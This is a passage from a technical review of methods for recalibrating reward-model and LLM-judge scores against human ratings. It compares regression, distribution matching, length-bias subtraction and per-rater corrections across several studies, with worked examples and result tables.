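A single map also works less well for a pairwise reward model, because the model's scores can include an arbitrary constant for each prompt. Adding the same constant to all of a prompt's scores doesn't change the loss. Suppose the scores would correlate at 0.8 with human ratings without these constants, and the constants are independent of both and have as much variance as the rest of the score. The correlation over all prompts is then 0.8/√2, or about 0.57, and linear regression gives recalibrated scores a standard deviation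 only 0.57 times that of the ratings.

Mean-and-variance matching leaves the correlation out of the slope:

g(r) = 3 + (1/0.62)(r − 3.2).

Mean-and-variance matching gives the corrected scores exactly the human mean and standard deviation, and a raw 4.44 becomes 5.0. Regression needs a model score and a human rating for each anchor. Matching needs only the two means and standard deviations, so the human ratings can come from different responses, provided both sets represent the same population. But if the model's scores were pure noise, regression would give every response a 3, while matching would rescale the noise to have the same mean and standard deviation as the human ratings.

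Quantile matching copies the whole shape of the human distribution. It sends the model's 90th percentile to the human 90th percentile, and so on for every other percentile:

g(r) = F_H⁻¹( F_M(r) ).

F_M(r) is the share of model scores at or below r, and F_H⁻¹(q) is the lowest rating such that at least a share q of human ratings are at or below it. When both distributions are normal, quantile matching is the same as mean-and-variance matching. Otherwise, it can stretch some parts of the scale more than others, which a linear map cannot do.

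Coarse scores make quantile matching less exact. Suppose a prompted judge gives 100 answers twenty 3s, seventy 4s and ten 5s, while people give them twelve 2s, eighteen 3s, forty 4s and thirty 5s. Ninety per cent of the judge's scores are 4 or lower, but the human ratings reach that percentage only at 5, so the formula turns every 4 into a 5. Eighty answers now share the top grade, and the judge's distinction between 4 and 5 is lost. Using the middle of each grade's percentile range avoids this tie, but then only ten answers get a 5. No order-preserving map of whole grades can produce thirty 5s, because all seventy 4s must get the same new grade.

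All these methods need more labels at the ends than in the middle. In the running example, the standard error of the regression line with 100 anchors is 0.08 at the mean but 0.18 at a raw score of 4.44. If there are enough unlabelled scores to estimate the model's distribution precisely, the standard error at the same point with 100 human ratings is about 0.17 for mean-and-variance matching and about 0.28 for quantile matching. Quantile matching has the larger error because the top of its map depends on the two or three highest ratings. Quadrupling the number of labels halves each of these errors.

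### Calibrated scores or human-like spread

At a correlation of 0.6, items the model scores two standard deviations above its mean have an average human rating of 4.2. Regression also gives them 4.2, but mean-and-variance matching gives them 5.0.

| | Raw | Regression | Mean-and-variance matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected score for a raw 4.44 | 4.44 | 4.2 | 5.0 |
| Average human rating of those items | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
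| Standard deviation | 0.62 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Mean squared error | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Correlation with ratings | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

To see where the errors come from, let the corrected score be 3 + kz, where z is the number of standard deviations by which the raw score exceeds its mean. The mean squared error is then

1 − ρ² + (k − ρ)².

The first part, 1 − ρ², is 0.64, and no linear map can remove it. The second part is zero for regression, where k = ρ = 0.6, and 0.16 for mean-and-variance matching, where k = 1. Matching the human spread therefore gives a larger error than leaving the scores unchanged, even though it also corrects the mean. When the correlation is below 0.5, matching gives a larger error than assigning every response the human mean.

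Quadratic weighted kappa favours stretching the scores, while squared error favours shrinking them. Kappa's baseline, the disagreement expected from random pairing, grows as the scores spread out. Among maps that get the mean right, kappa is highest when the spread matches that of the human scores. A study that reports only one of these metrics will therefore favour one map over the other, even if both order every response identically.

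A third goal requires scores even more spread out than human ones. If a developer wants responses that people rate 5 to score 5 on average, the factor k must be 1/ρ, or 1.67, which raises the mean squared error to 1.78. The same factor also gives the correct differences between policies on average. The true difference of 0.5 points shrinks to 0.18 under regression and 0.30 under mean-and-variance matching, but remains 0.5 when k is 1/ρ.

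The choice between these maps makes little difference when picking out the best responses. A threshold of 3.9 on the regression scores passes exactly the same responses as 4.5 on the matched scores, and about a third of those responses are excellent. The matched scores are more spread out, which makes it easier to choose a threshold that passes about the same share of responses as human raters would, but they probably overstate the quality of a response scored 5.0.

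The conflict between accuracy and spread shrinks as the model's correlation with human ratings rises. At a correlation of 0.9, regression keeps 90% of the human spread, and its mean squared error is 0.19, compared with 0.20 for mean-and-variance matching. At 0.3, the errors are 0.91 for regression and 1.40 for matching, and items that matching scores at 5.0 have an average human rating of only 3.6.

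### Seventeen correction methods on the same judges

In the broadest comparison, Subasic and colleagues prompted GPT-5, Kimi K3 and two smaller models to grade items from five datasets with human ratings on five-point scales. They fitted 17 correction methods, including a streaming version of quantile matching that keeps running counts of each grade and updates the map after every new label. They tested the corrections on a held-out 30% of the items.

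They used the Wasserstein distance to measure how well each method reproduced the human distribution. This is the average distance that scores would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The table gives medians over datasets and judges. The raw figures follow from the improvements the paper reports.

| Method | Mean absolute error | Wasserstein distance | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|
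| Raw scores | 0.77 | 0.36 | 42% |
| Streaming quantile matching | 0.53 | 0.26 | 55% |
| Linear regression | 0.55 | 0.36 | 56% |
| Isotonic regression | 0.57 | 0.40 | 57% |
| Platt scaling | 0.62 | 0.41 | 55% |

The distances fit the theory. Linear regression, isotonic regression and Platt scaling all reduced the error but left the distribution as far from the human one as before, or further. Quantile matching brought it closer because it directly targets the distance reported in the table.

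Quantile matching also had the lowest absolute error of these four methods, which seems surprising given the calculation above. One possible reason is that predicting the median, rather than the mean, minimises average absolute error. Suppose that, among items with the same model score, people rate 60% as 5 and 40% as 3. Predicting the mean, 4.2, gives an average absolute error of 0.96, whereas predicting 5 gives 0.80. The mean has the lower average squared error, 0.96 compared with 1.60. Another possible reason is that some of the paper's plots use each method's best checkpoint on the held-out items, which favours methods that refit many times.

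Correction didn't improve rank agreement. The median Spearman correlation was 0.494 and the median Kendall's tau was 0.450 both before and after correction, so any ties the maps created had no visible effect on these medians.

The paper doesn't report separate results for the best or worst items, and a map can do little to help there when the judge gives whole grades on a five-point scale. The map assigns one number to each grade, so if the judge gives a 4 to both good and excellent answers, they will still have the same score after mapping.

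One variant avoids this limitation by using the judge's probabilities for all five grades. It applies the quantile map to each grade and averages the results, weighted by probability. If the map turns 3 into 2 and leaves 4 and 5 alone, a certain 4 stays at 4, while an even split between 3 and 5 falls from an average of 4 to 3.5. The variant can therefore separate answers that had the same average grade, and it can also reorder answers. It had the lowest median Wasserstein distance, 0.24, with the same error of 0.53, but the paper gives no rank correlation for it alone.

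The methods needed few labels. After 200 labels, the typical run's error was 5 to 6% above its best, and after 100 labels it was about 9% above. For methods that fit everything at once, using the whole pool of labels instead of a tenth of it reduced error by only 4.3%. These figures describe average error, and the rare extremes contribute little to it.

No method worked well on BiGGen Bench, a dataset in which every item has its own grading criteria. A judge's 4 may mean different things under different criteria, but a single map has to treat every 4 the same way.

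Correction also narrowed the difference in error between small and large judges. On average over the methods, it closed 84% of the gap between GPT-OSS-20b and GPT-5, leaving the smaller model's absolute error within 0.023 points of the larger one's. The small judge can therefore replace the large one if only the error in the scores matters, but a monotone map can't improve the small judge's ordering.

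### More labels and more flexible curves

Morandi (2026), in *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether a flexible curve beats a straight line when labels are plentiful. Each label was the average of four GPT-4 ratings of an answer. Morandi simulated the judge's scores by applying a formula to these labels that lowered them, narrowed their spread, distorted the scale nonlinearly and added noise.

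The straight line came from Bayesian linear regression, which also gives a range of plausible slopes. The other method was a small neural network that defines a flow. Each raw score moves along the scale for one unit of time, at a speed the network sets, and its end point is the corrected score. Morandi trained the flow to minimise squared error, so it also estimates the average reference score and should produce a narrow spread of scores when the judge is noisy. Both methods used either 100 or 1,500 anchors, and the test set had 200 items.

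| Method | Anchors | Mean absolute error | Pearson | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw judge | – | 0.738 | 0.896 | 0.156 |
| Linear | 100 | 0.356 | 0.896 | 0.031 |
| Linear | 1,500 | 0.359 | 0.896 | 0.037 |
| Flow | 100 | 0.340 | 0.917 | 0.058 |
| Flow | 1,500 | 0.320 | 0.922 | 0.026 |

The last column gives the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the corrected and reference distributions. Morandi concludes that the linear method is better with 100 anchors, because it matches the reference distribution about twice as well, and that the flow is better with 1,500.

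The evidence doesn't support the first half of that conclusion, because the table comes from a single random draw of the data. When Morandi repeated the linear fit on 50 draws, its average divergence with 100 anchors was 0.060, about the same as the flow's single result of 0.058. The flow has no repeated runs, so it is unclear which method does better with 100 anchors. The 50 draws do support the claim that a line stops improving early, since its average error was 0.387 with 100 anchors and 0.384 with 1,500.

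The flow raises Pearson correlation by straightening the bent scale, not by ranking answers better. It moves all scores along the same line under the same rule, so one score can't overtake another, because if they met they would continue together. Apart from numerical error and some random noise that Morandi adds to estimate uncertainty, the flow is therefore a strictly increasing map, which leaves Spearman correlation unchanged. The raw judge's Spearman correlation was 0.838, and the paper doesn't report the value after correction.

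This judge was also unusually good, with a correlation of about 0.9, so calibration and spread hardly conflicted. A linear fit keeps 90% of the reference spread at that correlation, but would keep only half at the correlations near 0.5 that Subasic and colleagues found for real judges.

Morandi suggests monitoring the slope of the fitted line and investigating the judge if the slope may have fallen below 0.3. However, noise in the judge lowers the slope and compression raises it, so a judge with perfect correlation and half the human spread has a slope of 2. In the running example, the slope is 0.97, well above 0.3, even though the correlation is only 0.6. The correlation would be a better warning sign.

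Quantile matching cannot move an item below one that the judge scored lower, because neither step of the quantile map ever decreases. The paper's warning that an item with a high judge score might get a low corrected score is therefore wrong if "low" means relative to other items. The real danger, described above, is that quantile matching stretches a judge's scores to the human spread however little they have to do with quality.

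### Regression followed by stretching

*NaiAD* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) uses both approaches in turn on a dataset of about 59,000 chatbot answers that contain advertisements. A prompted judge scored each answer from 1 to 5 for relevance, coherence, effectiveness of the advertisement and the reader's likely interest in clicking. Six people scored 684 of the answers as anchors.

Their first step predicted the human score from the judge's score and a measure of its confidence, using regression for relevance and coherence, and decision trees for the other two qualities. The team saw that this squeezed extreme scores towards the middle, so their second step applied mean-and-variance matching and cut off anything outside the range from 1 to 5.

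The distributions moved closer to the human ones on all four qualities. The Wasserstein distance fell from 0.46 to 0.14 for relevance, from 0.89 to 0.14 for coherence, from 0.64 to 0.23 for effectiveness and from 0.37 to 0.29 for interest in clicking. The paper is unclear about whether these distances were measured before or after the stretching. It reports no rank correlation with the human scores and no error for individual answers after the stretching.

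We can estimate how much the stretching increased the error. For interest in clicking, the first step explained 33% of the variance in human scores, so its mean squared error was 67% of that variance. If its predictions were calibrated, their correlation with the human scores was about 0.57, and stretching them to the full human spread would raise the error to about 86% of the variance.

The cut-off also creates ties among the highest-scoring responses, where discrimination matters most. In the running example, mean-and-variance matching pushes 2.3% of responses above 5, and the cut-off gives them all the same score. Two of the best advertisements that Zhang and colleagues print score exactly 5.0000 for both effectiveness and interest in clicking, so those scores do not show which is better.

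Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, also fit a regression first and stretch the scores afterwards. Their judge fills in a checklist, a regression fitted on 200 human-scored examples combines the answers into one score, and quantile matching maps that score to the human scale. On student essays graded by GPT-4o, the full method reached a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.71, against 0.44 when the model gave a grade directly. With Llama-3.1-8B grading summaries, it reached only 0.21, below the 0.26 of an uncorrected checklist method.

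The rival methods in that comparison had no correction, and kappa tends to be higher when scores have a human-like spread, so part of the gain on essays probably comes from the quantile map. Hong and colleagues report that further tests show correction doesn't explain the whole gain. The regression step can improve the ordering here because it weights many checklist answers. With only one score, it would add nothing, because a line with a positive slope leaves every percentile unchanged and quantile matching would give the same result without it.

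### Trained reward models

There is less direct evidence on trained reward models. Thies, Bengs and colleagues (*Calibrated Preference Learning*, 2026) measured the calibration of Bradley-Terry reward models on RewardBench 2, a benchmark in which one of four responses to each prompt is correct. They used the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to more than two items, to turn each model's four scores into probabilities that each response was the best. They then compared these probabilities with how often the responses were correct. The labels are the benchmark's correct answers, so the study does not test agreement with a human rating scale.

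Models with higher accuracy tended to be better calibrated. The relationship was strongest for safety and for spotting off-topic answers, and weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that answers in the last two areas are rarely partly right, since a small mistake can make a whole answer wrong.

They did not recalibrate the models, so some of the differences may come only from the scale of the scores. Suppose a model gives four responses scores of 2, 1, 1 and 0. Exponentiating the scores and dividing by their sum gives the first response a 53% chance of being best. Halving every score lowers that to 39% without changing accuracy. A fairer comparison would fit a temperature to each model before measuring the remaining miscalibration.

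Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) tested recalibration on process reward models in *Know What You Don't Know*. These models score each step of a solution, and developers often read the score as the probability that the solution will end in a correct answer. To check this, the team had a language model complete each partial solution several times and used the fraction of correct answers, rather than human scores, as the label.

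The reward models' scores were too high, especially on hard problems. For solutions by one reasoning model, the expected calibration error was 0.11 on MATH500, a set of math problems similar to the reward model's training data, and 0.51 on problems from AIME, a much harder competition. Park and colleagues tried temperature scaling, isotonic regression and histogram binning, which replaces each score with the average success rate in its bin. These methods helped when nearly all of a reward model's scores were too high by a similar amount, but they typically left scores poorly calibrated on AIME.

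A single map cannot correct for such a difference between problem sets. Suppose a score of 0.8 corresponds to a 70% success rate on ordinary problems and 20% on competition problems. A map fitted on ordinary problems turns 0.8 into 0.7 everywhere, and one fitted on an even mixture turns it into 0.45, which is wrong for both. The team retrained the model's output layer so that the correction could depend on the problem and the step, which reduced the error on AIME from 0.51 to 0.07.

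A low calibration error on hard problems can be misleading, however. The weakest language model in the study solved only 0.4% of AIME problems in a single attempt, and the retrained reward model's calibration error for it was 0.004. Predicting failure every time would have done about as well. The paper notes this weakness of binned calibration errors.

Calibrated probabilities are still useful for deciding how many solutions to sample, which rankings alone cannot determine. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a 99% chance of at least one success requires log(0.01)/log(1 − p) attempts, which is 7 when p is 0.5 and 44 when p is 0.1. If a reward model outputs 0.5 when the true probability is 0.1, the developer will stop after 7 attempts and have only a 52% chance of at least one success.

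In Park and colleagues' experiments on MATH500, a small Llama model answered 47.6% of problems correctly when the reward model chose the best of 64 attempts. When the raw scores determined the number of attempts, the Llama model made about one attempt per problem and accuracy fell to 22.8%. With the retrained reward model's estimates, accuracy reached 46.2% with 64% as many attempts as the best-of-64 baseline. They used the retrained model only to set the number of attempts and kept the original scores to choose the best answer, because that choice depends only on the ranking.

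Roitman points out that when a reward model guides policy training, the policy's responses change as it improves, so a map fitted to an earlier version's responses may no longer be accurate. The developer then has to collect new human ratings during training, including ratings of the high-scoring responses that training pushes the policy towards.

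## Corrections that use length, prompt or rater

A correction that uses a response's length, prompt or rater as well as its score can give different values to two responses with equal scores, which a correction based on the score alone cannot do. It can also rank one response above another that the model scored higher, so it can raise or lower rank agreement.

Suppose a model's scores correlate at 0.6 with human ratings, as in the earlier example, and at 0.5 with length. A developer subtracts the part of each score that length predicts. If length itself correlates at c with the human ratings, the corrected scores correlate with them at

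(0.6 − 0.5c) / √(1 − 0.5²).

If length has nothing to do with quality, c is 0 and the correlation rises from 0.6 to 0.69. If c is 0.5, the correlation falls to 0.40. It stays the same when c is about 0.16. The scores and lengths could be identical in all these cases, so a developer needs human ratings to know which one applies. The subtraction also narrows the spread of the scores by 13%, whatever c is.

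### Subtracting the expected score at each length

Many reward models favour longer responses regardless of quality. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, correct for this without human ratings. They treat each score as a true reward plus a bonus that depends only on length. They assume that the true reward is unrelated to length, that the bonus changes slowly with length, and that the data contain enough responses of every length. The average score at a given length then equals the bonus plus a constant, which cancels when we compare two responses.

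To apply the method, a developer scores a batch of responses and records each one's length in characters. In the simplest version, the expected score at a given length is the average score of all responses within a fixed distance of that length. Huang and colleagues set this distance to the average difference in length between the two responses in a pair.

The right distance is hard to choose because it must be short enough that the bonus is nearly constant but long enough to include many responses. The main version therefore uses locally weighted regression. For each length, the algorithm fits a straight line to the scores of a fixed share of the batch, the responses closest in length. Each response has weight (1 − (d/D)³)³, where d is its distance from the target length and D is the distance of the farthest response included, so a response halfway to the edge has a weight of 0.67. The line's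 value at the target length is the expected score. The algorithm then repeats the fit three times, each time giving less weight to responses far from the fitted curve, so that a few outliers cannot distort it.

The developer subtracts the expected score for a response's length from its actual score, then compares the corrected scores. Suppose response A has 1,200 characters and a score of 2.3, while response B has 400 characters and a score of 1.8. If the expected scores at those lengths are 1.9 and 0.9, the corrected scores are 0.4 and 0.9, so B now ranks above A.

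Huang and colleagues tested the method on 33 Bradley-Terry reward models. Local regression raised their RewardBench scores by about 2.9 points on average, or by 3.11 when the team first subtracted a small fixed penalty for every character. Five models scored lower with regression alone, but none by much more than a point. The average absolute correlation between score and length fell from 0.29 to 0.02, and models with a stronger length bias tended to gain more. Correcting for headers, lists and bold text instead of length added 1.9 points. Correcting for both added 2.6, less than correcting for length alone, perhaps because long responses tend to have more formatting.

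RewardBench results, however, overstate the benefit of this kind of correction, because always choosing the shorter response gets 60% of the benchmark's pairs right, and 90% in the subset of hard chat questions. This corresponds to a negative c in the formula above, which makes the subtraction more helpful. The team got the largest average gain by subtracting 1.4 times the estimated length effect, which leaves the scores favouring short responses.

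The corrected scores also changed later training. For each of about 60,000 prompts, Huang and colleagues took five responses from a chat model and used a reward model to pick the best and the worst. They then trained the chat model on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which does not use reinforcement learning. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained chat model's answers to a baseline's, after a statistical adjustment for length.

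| Policy and reward model | Win rate, raw scores | Win rate, corrected | Characters, raw scores | Characters, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, FsfairX | 41.8% | 51.4% | 2,404 | 1,867 |
| Llama-3-8B, GRM | 41.0% | 50.5% | 2,438 | 1,858 |
| Gemma-2-9B, FsfairX | 62.8% | 69.5% | 2,365 | 1,798 |
| Gemma-2-9B, GRM | 63.2% | 70.5% | 2,106 | 1,780 |

DPO training also lowered the policies' average performance on eight standard benchmarks, and the correction reduced this drop. The win rates are weaker evidence than they look, because the measure removes an estimated effect of length. It does not show whether people would miss the detail that the shorter answers leave out.

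### When length reflects quality or the prompt

People may prefer a longer answer because it explains more, in which case the correction subtracts some of the reward for quality. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption can fail for some kinds of prompt, such as those that ask for a concise answer, and suggest adjusting the strength of the correction for them. Choosing the right strength requires some knowledge of what people prefer, and the method was meant to work without that knowledge.

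Pooling responses to different prompts causes another problem. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, applied the same correction to five reward models and used them for best-of-n selection. On AlpacaEval, which contains general instructions, the average absolute correlation between score and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037 over all responses. But best-of-n only compares responses to the same prompt, and among those responses the four strongest models favoured shorter ones after the correction. For three of the four, the correlation with length was stronger than before. On GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems, all five corrected models favoured longer responses, and the four strongest did so more than before.

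The selected responses' length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval fell in two cases and rose in two others, and their accuracy on GSM8K fell by 3.6 points in one case.

Differences between prompts can produce this pattern. Suppose that answers to a prompt asking for an explanation average 1,500 characters and a score of 3, that answers to a factual question average 300 characters and a score of 1, and that length makes no difference to the scores within either prompt. A line fitted to all the responses rises by 2 points over 1,200 characters, so subtracting it lowers an explanation's score by half a point for every extra 300 characters. The pairwise loss makes this error more likely because it doesn't constrain the constant added to all of a prompt's scores. Fitting the curve to differences within each prompt would avoid the error, but it needs several scored responses per prompt.

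Correcting for length can also change a policy's behaviour in ways unrelated to length. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B with reinforcement learning and subtracted a fixed penalty per token from the reward. The strongest penalty shortened responses from 204 tokens to 170, but accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%, while the policy's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Training without the penalty left accuracy and confidence at their starting levels. A length penalty discourages hedging, which may explain the rise in confidence. They also prove that no measurement on a fixed set of responses can rule out such side effects, even when the true rewards are known, because the side effects depend on the responses the trained policy produces.

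### Fitting the length curve during training

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, correct for length during training rather than post-hoc. They first train an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model, then a small network that predicts its scores from length alone. In the last stage, they alternate between the two models, training each for eight steps at a time. The reward model's loss in this stage is the Bradley-Terry loss plus the absolute correlation between its scores and the small network's predictions. The added term discourages the scores from following the network's latest fit to length.

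The fitted curve rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and sometimes fell slightly. A fixed penalty per token cannot fit this shape. The local regression of Huang and colleagues can, but Zhao and colleagues did not compare it with retraining, so it is unclear whether retraining improves on local regression, which takes less compute.

They compared their method with a fixed penalty and with ODIN, which trains separate outputs for length and quality. The table gives the percentage of test pairs that each model ranked the same way people did.

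| Method | Qwen, all pairs | Qwen, longer preferred | Qwen, shorter preferred | Gemma, all pairs | Gemma, longer preferred | Gemma, shorter preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 70.1 | 80.7 | 56.9 | 66.4 | 80.9 | 47.6 |
| Fixed penalty | 70.5 | 79.8 | 59.0 | 67.3 | 79.4 | 51.8 |
| ODIN | 70.1 | 78.6 | 59.5 | 67.8 | 76.8 | 56.7 |
| Bias fitting | 69.8 | 73.6 | 65.7 | 67.3 | 69.1 | 66.4 |

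Bias fitting made the models almost equally accurate whether people preferred the longer or the shorter response, but it hardly changed overall rank agreement. With Qwen, accuracy fell by 7.1 points on pairs where people preferred the longer response and rose by 8.8 points where they preferred the shorter one. People preferred the longer response in 58% of pairs, so the two changes nearly cancelled out.

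Zhao and colleagues argue that the drop only shows that the model no longer uses a shortcut, since always choosing the longer response would get every pair in that column right. This may be true, but people labelled the pairs in both columns, so each extra error still contradicts a human judgement. Zhao and colleagues also concede that people may truly prefer longer answers to some degree.

The gains were clearer when the corrected models chose the best of eight responses. GPT-4 preferred the selected responses to the starting model's outputs 76.4% of the time with Qwen, compared with 73.8% for the standard reward model, and 67.8% of the time with Gemma, compared with 65.8%. These win rates are not adjusted for length, and the selected responses were 15% and 29% shorter, respectively. GPT-4 therefore judged the top choice to be better even where pairwise accuracy had not improved. Neither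 this study nor that of Huang and colleagues tests how well the corrected models separate the best and worst responses on a human rating scale.

### Essay scores and essay length

*Close in Order, Off in Scale* (Rangel and Davalos, 2026) reports results for prompted judges at both ends of a human scale, and the useful correction in that study rewarded length. The judges were 22 general language models, which graded American school essays from 1 to 6 with an official rubric. The 18 open-weight models graded 1,000 essays, while the four proprietary models graded only the first 50.

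The median open model's scores had 0.62 times the spread of the human scores. Across all the open models, 97% of scores were 2, 3 or 4, compared with 85% of human scores. Essays that people scored 6 received 4.00 on average, and essays that people scored 1 received 2.15. The median model matched the human score on only 3% of the 72 essays that people scored 5 or 6, and on 8% of the 79 that they scored 1.

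Rangel and Davalos's figures seem to contradict their conclusion that calibration limits the judges more than ability does. The median Spearman correlation between the judges' scores and the human ones was 0.53. If the Pearson correlation was similar, a perfectly calibrated judge's scores would have about 0.53 times the spread of the human scores, so the judges' 0.62 is, if anything, slightly too wide. To use more of the scale accurately, the judges would have to order the essays better.

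Essay length supplied much of the missing information. Human scores correlated with length at 0.73, but the median model's scores correlated at only 0.42. The median model scored the shortest fifth of essays 0.52 points too high and the longest fifth 0.78 points too low.

For the correction, Rangel and Davalos drew a sample of human-scored essays and used it to fit a single number s for each essay. In one version, s combined the mean score m from the three best judges with the natural logarithm of the number of words. One fit with 100 essays gave

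s = −6.91 + 0.57m + 1.39 log(words).

They then set five cut-points that divide s into the six grades. The cut-points start where the share of essays in each grade matches the human share, as in quantile matching, and then move one at a time to maximise quadratic weighted kappa on the sample. In this fit, an essay needed an s above 2.52 for a 3, above 3.43 for a 4 and above 4.08 for a 5. One 610-word essay that all three judges graded 3 has an s of about 3.7, so it gets a 4, compared with a human score of 5.

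The formula can also reverse the judges' ranking. A 250-word essay that all three judges graded 4 has an s of about 3.0 and earns a 3, so it falls below the longer essay that they graded 3. Doubling the number of words adds 0.96 to s, the same increase as if every judge had graded the essay 1.7 points higher.

The table shows average results over 40 random samples of 100 scored essays, with the remaining essays as the test set. A large error is a score that differs from the human score by at least two points. The last column estimates the share of each method's 1s, 5s and 6s that fell at the correct end of the scale, counting a 5 or 6 as correct if people gave either. The paper does not report this share, but it follows roughly from the recall figures and the proportion of scores outside the middle three grades.

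| Method | Kappa | Recall of 5s and 6s | Recall of 1s | Large errors | Precision at the ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best judge, uncorrected | 0.575 | 9% | 21% | 6.6% | about 75% |
| Best judge with cut-points | 0.538 | 53% | 54% | 19.6% | about 25% |
| Three judges with cut-points | 0.621 | 49% | 52% | 10.2% | about 40% |
| Length only | 0.688 | 58% | 35% | 6.1% | about 35% |
| Three judges and length | 0.758 | 71% | 45% | 3.2% | about 50% |

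Cut-points on the best single judge raised recall of the top essays from 9% to 53%, but they tripled the large errors and lowered kappa. Nearly all of the judge's grades are 2, 3 or 4, so the cut-points can only produce more 5s and 6s by promoting whole groups of essays, most of which don't belong at the top. Five cut-points are also easy to overfit. With 400 scored essays, kappa was 0.601, slightly above the uncorrected judge's 0.590.

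Adding length cut large errors to 3.2% and raised recall of the top essays to 71%, because it separated essays that the judges had graded the same. But only about half of the combined method's extreme scores were right. The sample had just ten essays with a human score of 6, so the study provides little evidence about ordering within the top group.

Essay length alone predicted scores better than any open judge, the best of which reached a kappa of 0.604 on all 1,000 essays. Combining length with the judges did better than length alone at every sample size. With only 25 scored essays, the combination reached 0.716, compared with 0.745 between two human raters on this dataset. Newer proprietary models may need less correction. Claude Fable 5.1 reached 0.748 without any, but that was on 50 essays, and the 95% interval runs from 0.59 to 0.85.

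Rangel and Davalos also fitted the formula on six essay topics and tested it on the seventh. Average kappa was 0.74 for the combination, 0.67 for length alone and 0.58 for the best uncorrected judge. The exception was car-free cities, the topic with the longest essays. The uncorrected judge scored 0.70 there and the combination 0.63, because the relation between length and score on the other topics did not carry over. They recommend fitting the length term separately for each topic where scored essays are available.

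Rangel and Davalos warn against using length to score essays when the result matters to the student. Human raters may reward length more than the rubric justifies, and a correction fitted to their scores would do the same. Students could also raise their grades by padding their essays. They suggest reporting the length-only result as a baseline, so that readers can see how much better a judge agrees with people than length alone does.

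Huang and colleagues subtract an effect of length, while the essay formula adds one. The sign and size of the added effect come from human scores rather than from an assumption that length should have no effect. A reward-model developer with 100 rated responses could estimate the effect in the same way, but the corrected scores would then reflect whatever biases the raters have.

### One line per rater

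Raters also use scales differently. One person may rarely go below 60 out of 100, while another gives the same responses 40s. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, fits a separate line for each rater,

rating = a·r + b,

where r is the reward model's score, the slope a shows how strongly this person's ratings respond to it, and the offset b shows how generous the person is.

A line fitted to a handful of ratings is unreliable, so Raj pulls each rater's slope and offset towards the average over all raters. The rater's own estimate gets the weight

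w = τ² / (τ² + V),

where τ² is the variance of the true values across raters and V is the sampling variance of this rater's estimate. Suppose true offsets have a standard deviation of 10 points and individual ratings have noise of 20 points. After four ratings, V is 400/4 = 100 and w is 0.5, so a rater who seems 16 points more generous than average gets an adjustment of 8. After 36 ratings, w is 0.9.

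Raj tested this on 1,394 people who had rated chatbot responses from 0 to 100 in the PRISM dataset, with a reward model trained on preferences from the same dataset. The root mean squared error was 25.5 points with one line for everyone, 23.7 with a separate unadjusted line for each rater, and 23.3 with the adjusted lines, which is 8.6% lower than with the shared line. Most of the gain came from the offsets, which reduced the error by 7.5% on their own, compared with 0.7% for the slopes. Adjusting the offsets helped even when Raj shuffled the reward scores at random, which means much of the improvement comes from learning how generous each person is, regardless of the response.

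Accuracy on preference pairs was 68.3% both with the shared line and with the lines adjusted for each rater. The same person judges both responses in a pair, so both predicted ratings go through the same line, and a line with a positive slope keeps them in the same order. Only one of the 1,394 raters had a negative slope. With that exception, the correction can change the order of two predicted ratings only if they are for different raters.

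The adjusted lines beat the shared line once a rater had given at least five ratings. With about three ratings they did worse, and unadjusted lines needed 20 to match the shared line. Even with all the data, predictions became less accurate for 28% of raters. This is especially likely for people with unusual standards and few ratings, because the method pulls their lines towards the average. In another test, on ratings of how coherent responses were, the error fell by 42% with a Phi-3 reward model but rose by 171% with one built on Llama-3-8B. A developer should therefore check the correction on held-out ratings before using it.

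Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark*, correct a prompted judge's predictions separately for each user. The judge, Qwen3-8B, reads a summary of the user's past ratings and predicts, on a scale from 1 to 5, how satisfied the user will be with each of an assistant's replies. One correction shifts the predictions so that their average matches the user's past average. The other uses quantile matching to fit the predictions to the distribution of the user's past ratings.

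On a subset of 20 users, kappa rose from 0.281 to 0.339 with the shift and to 0.337 with quantile matching. The F1 score for detecting replies that users rated 3 or lower rose from 0.351 to 0.393 with the shift and to 0.405 with quantile matching. Reading the user's history mattered much more than either correction, since kappa without it was only 0.071. Both corrections assume that the user is about as satisfied as before, so they hide much of the drop in satisfaction if the assistant handles a new task badly.

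A rater correction has limited use for a general reward model, because Raj's method falls back on the shared line when there is no particular reader to predict for. The correction is more useful for predicting one person's reaction, or for adjusting the ratings in an anchor set when different people rated different items. Without that adjustment, a map fitted to the ratings may reflect a rater's generosity rather than the quality of the responses.

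### Offsets between prompts

The pairwise loss doesn't determine the constant added to all of a prompt's scores, and subtracting the prompt's average score is one way to try to correct for this. As described earlier, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that this subtraction lowered the ratings of the responses selected from a pool of many prompts. They estimated each prompt's average from 12 extra responses written by two small language models, then kept the top 30% of the pool.

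The change in the selected set's average rating equals the share of responses replaced times the difference in average rating between the new responses and the old ones. For Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a pairwise model, the subtraction replaced half of the selected responses. The new responses averaged 2.65 and the ones they replaced averaged 3.31, so the set's average fell by 0.5 × 0.66 = 0.33 points. The subtraction had dropped responses from prompts with good responses and added responses from prompts with poor ones.

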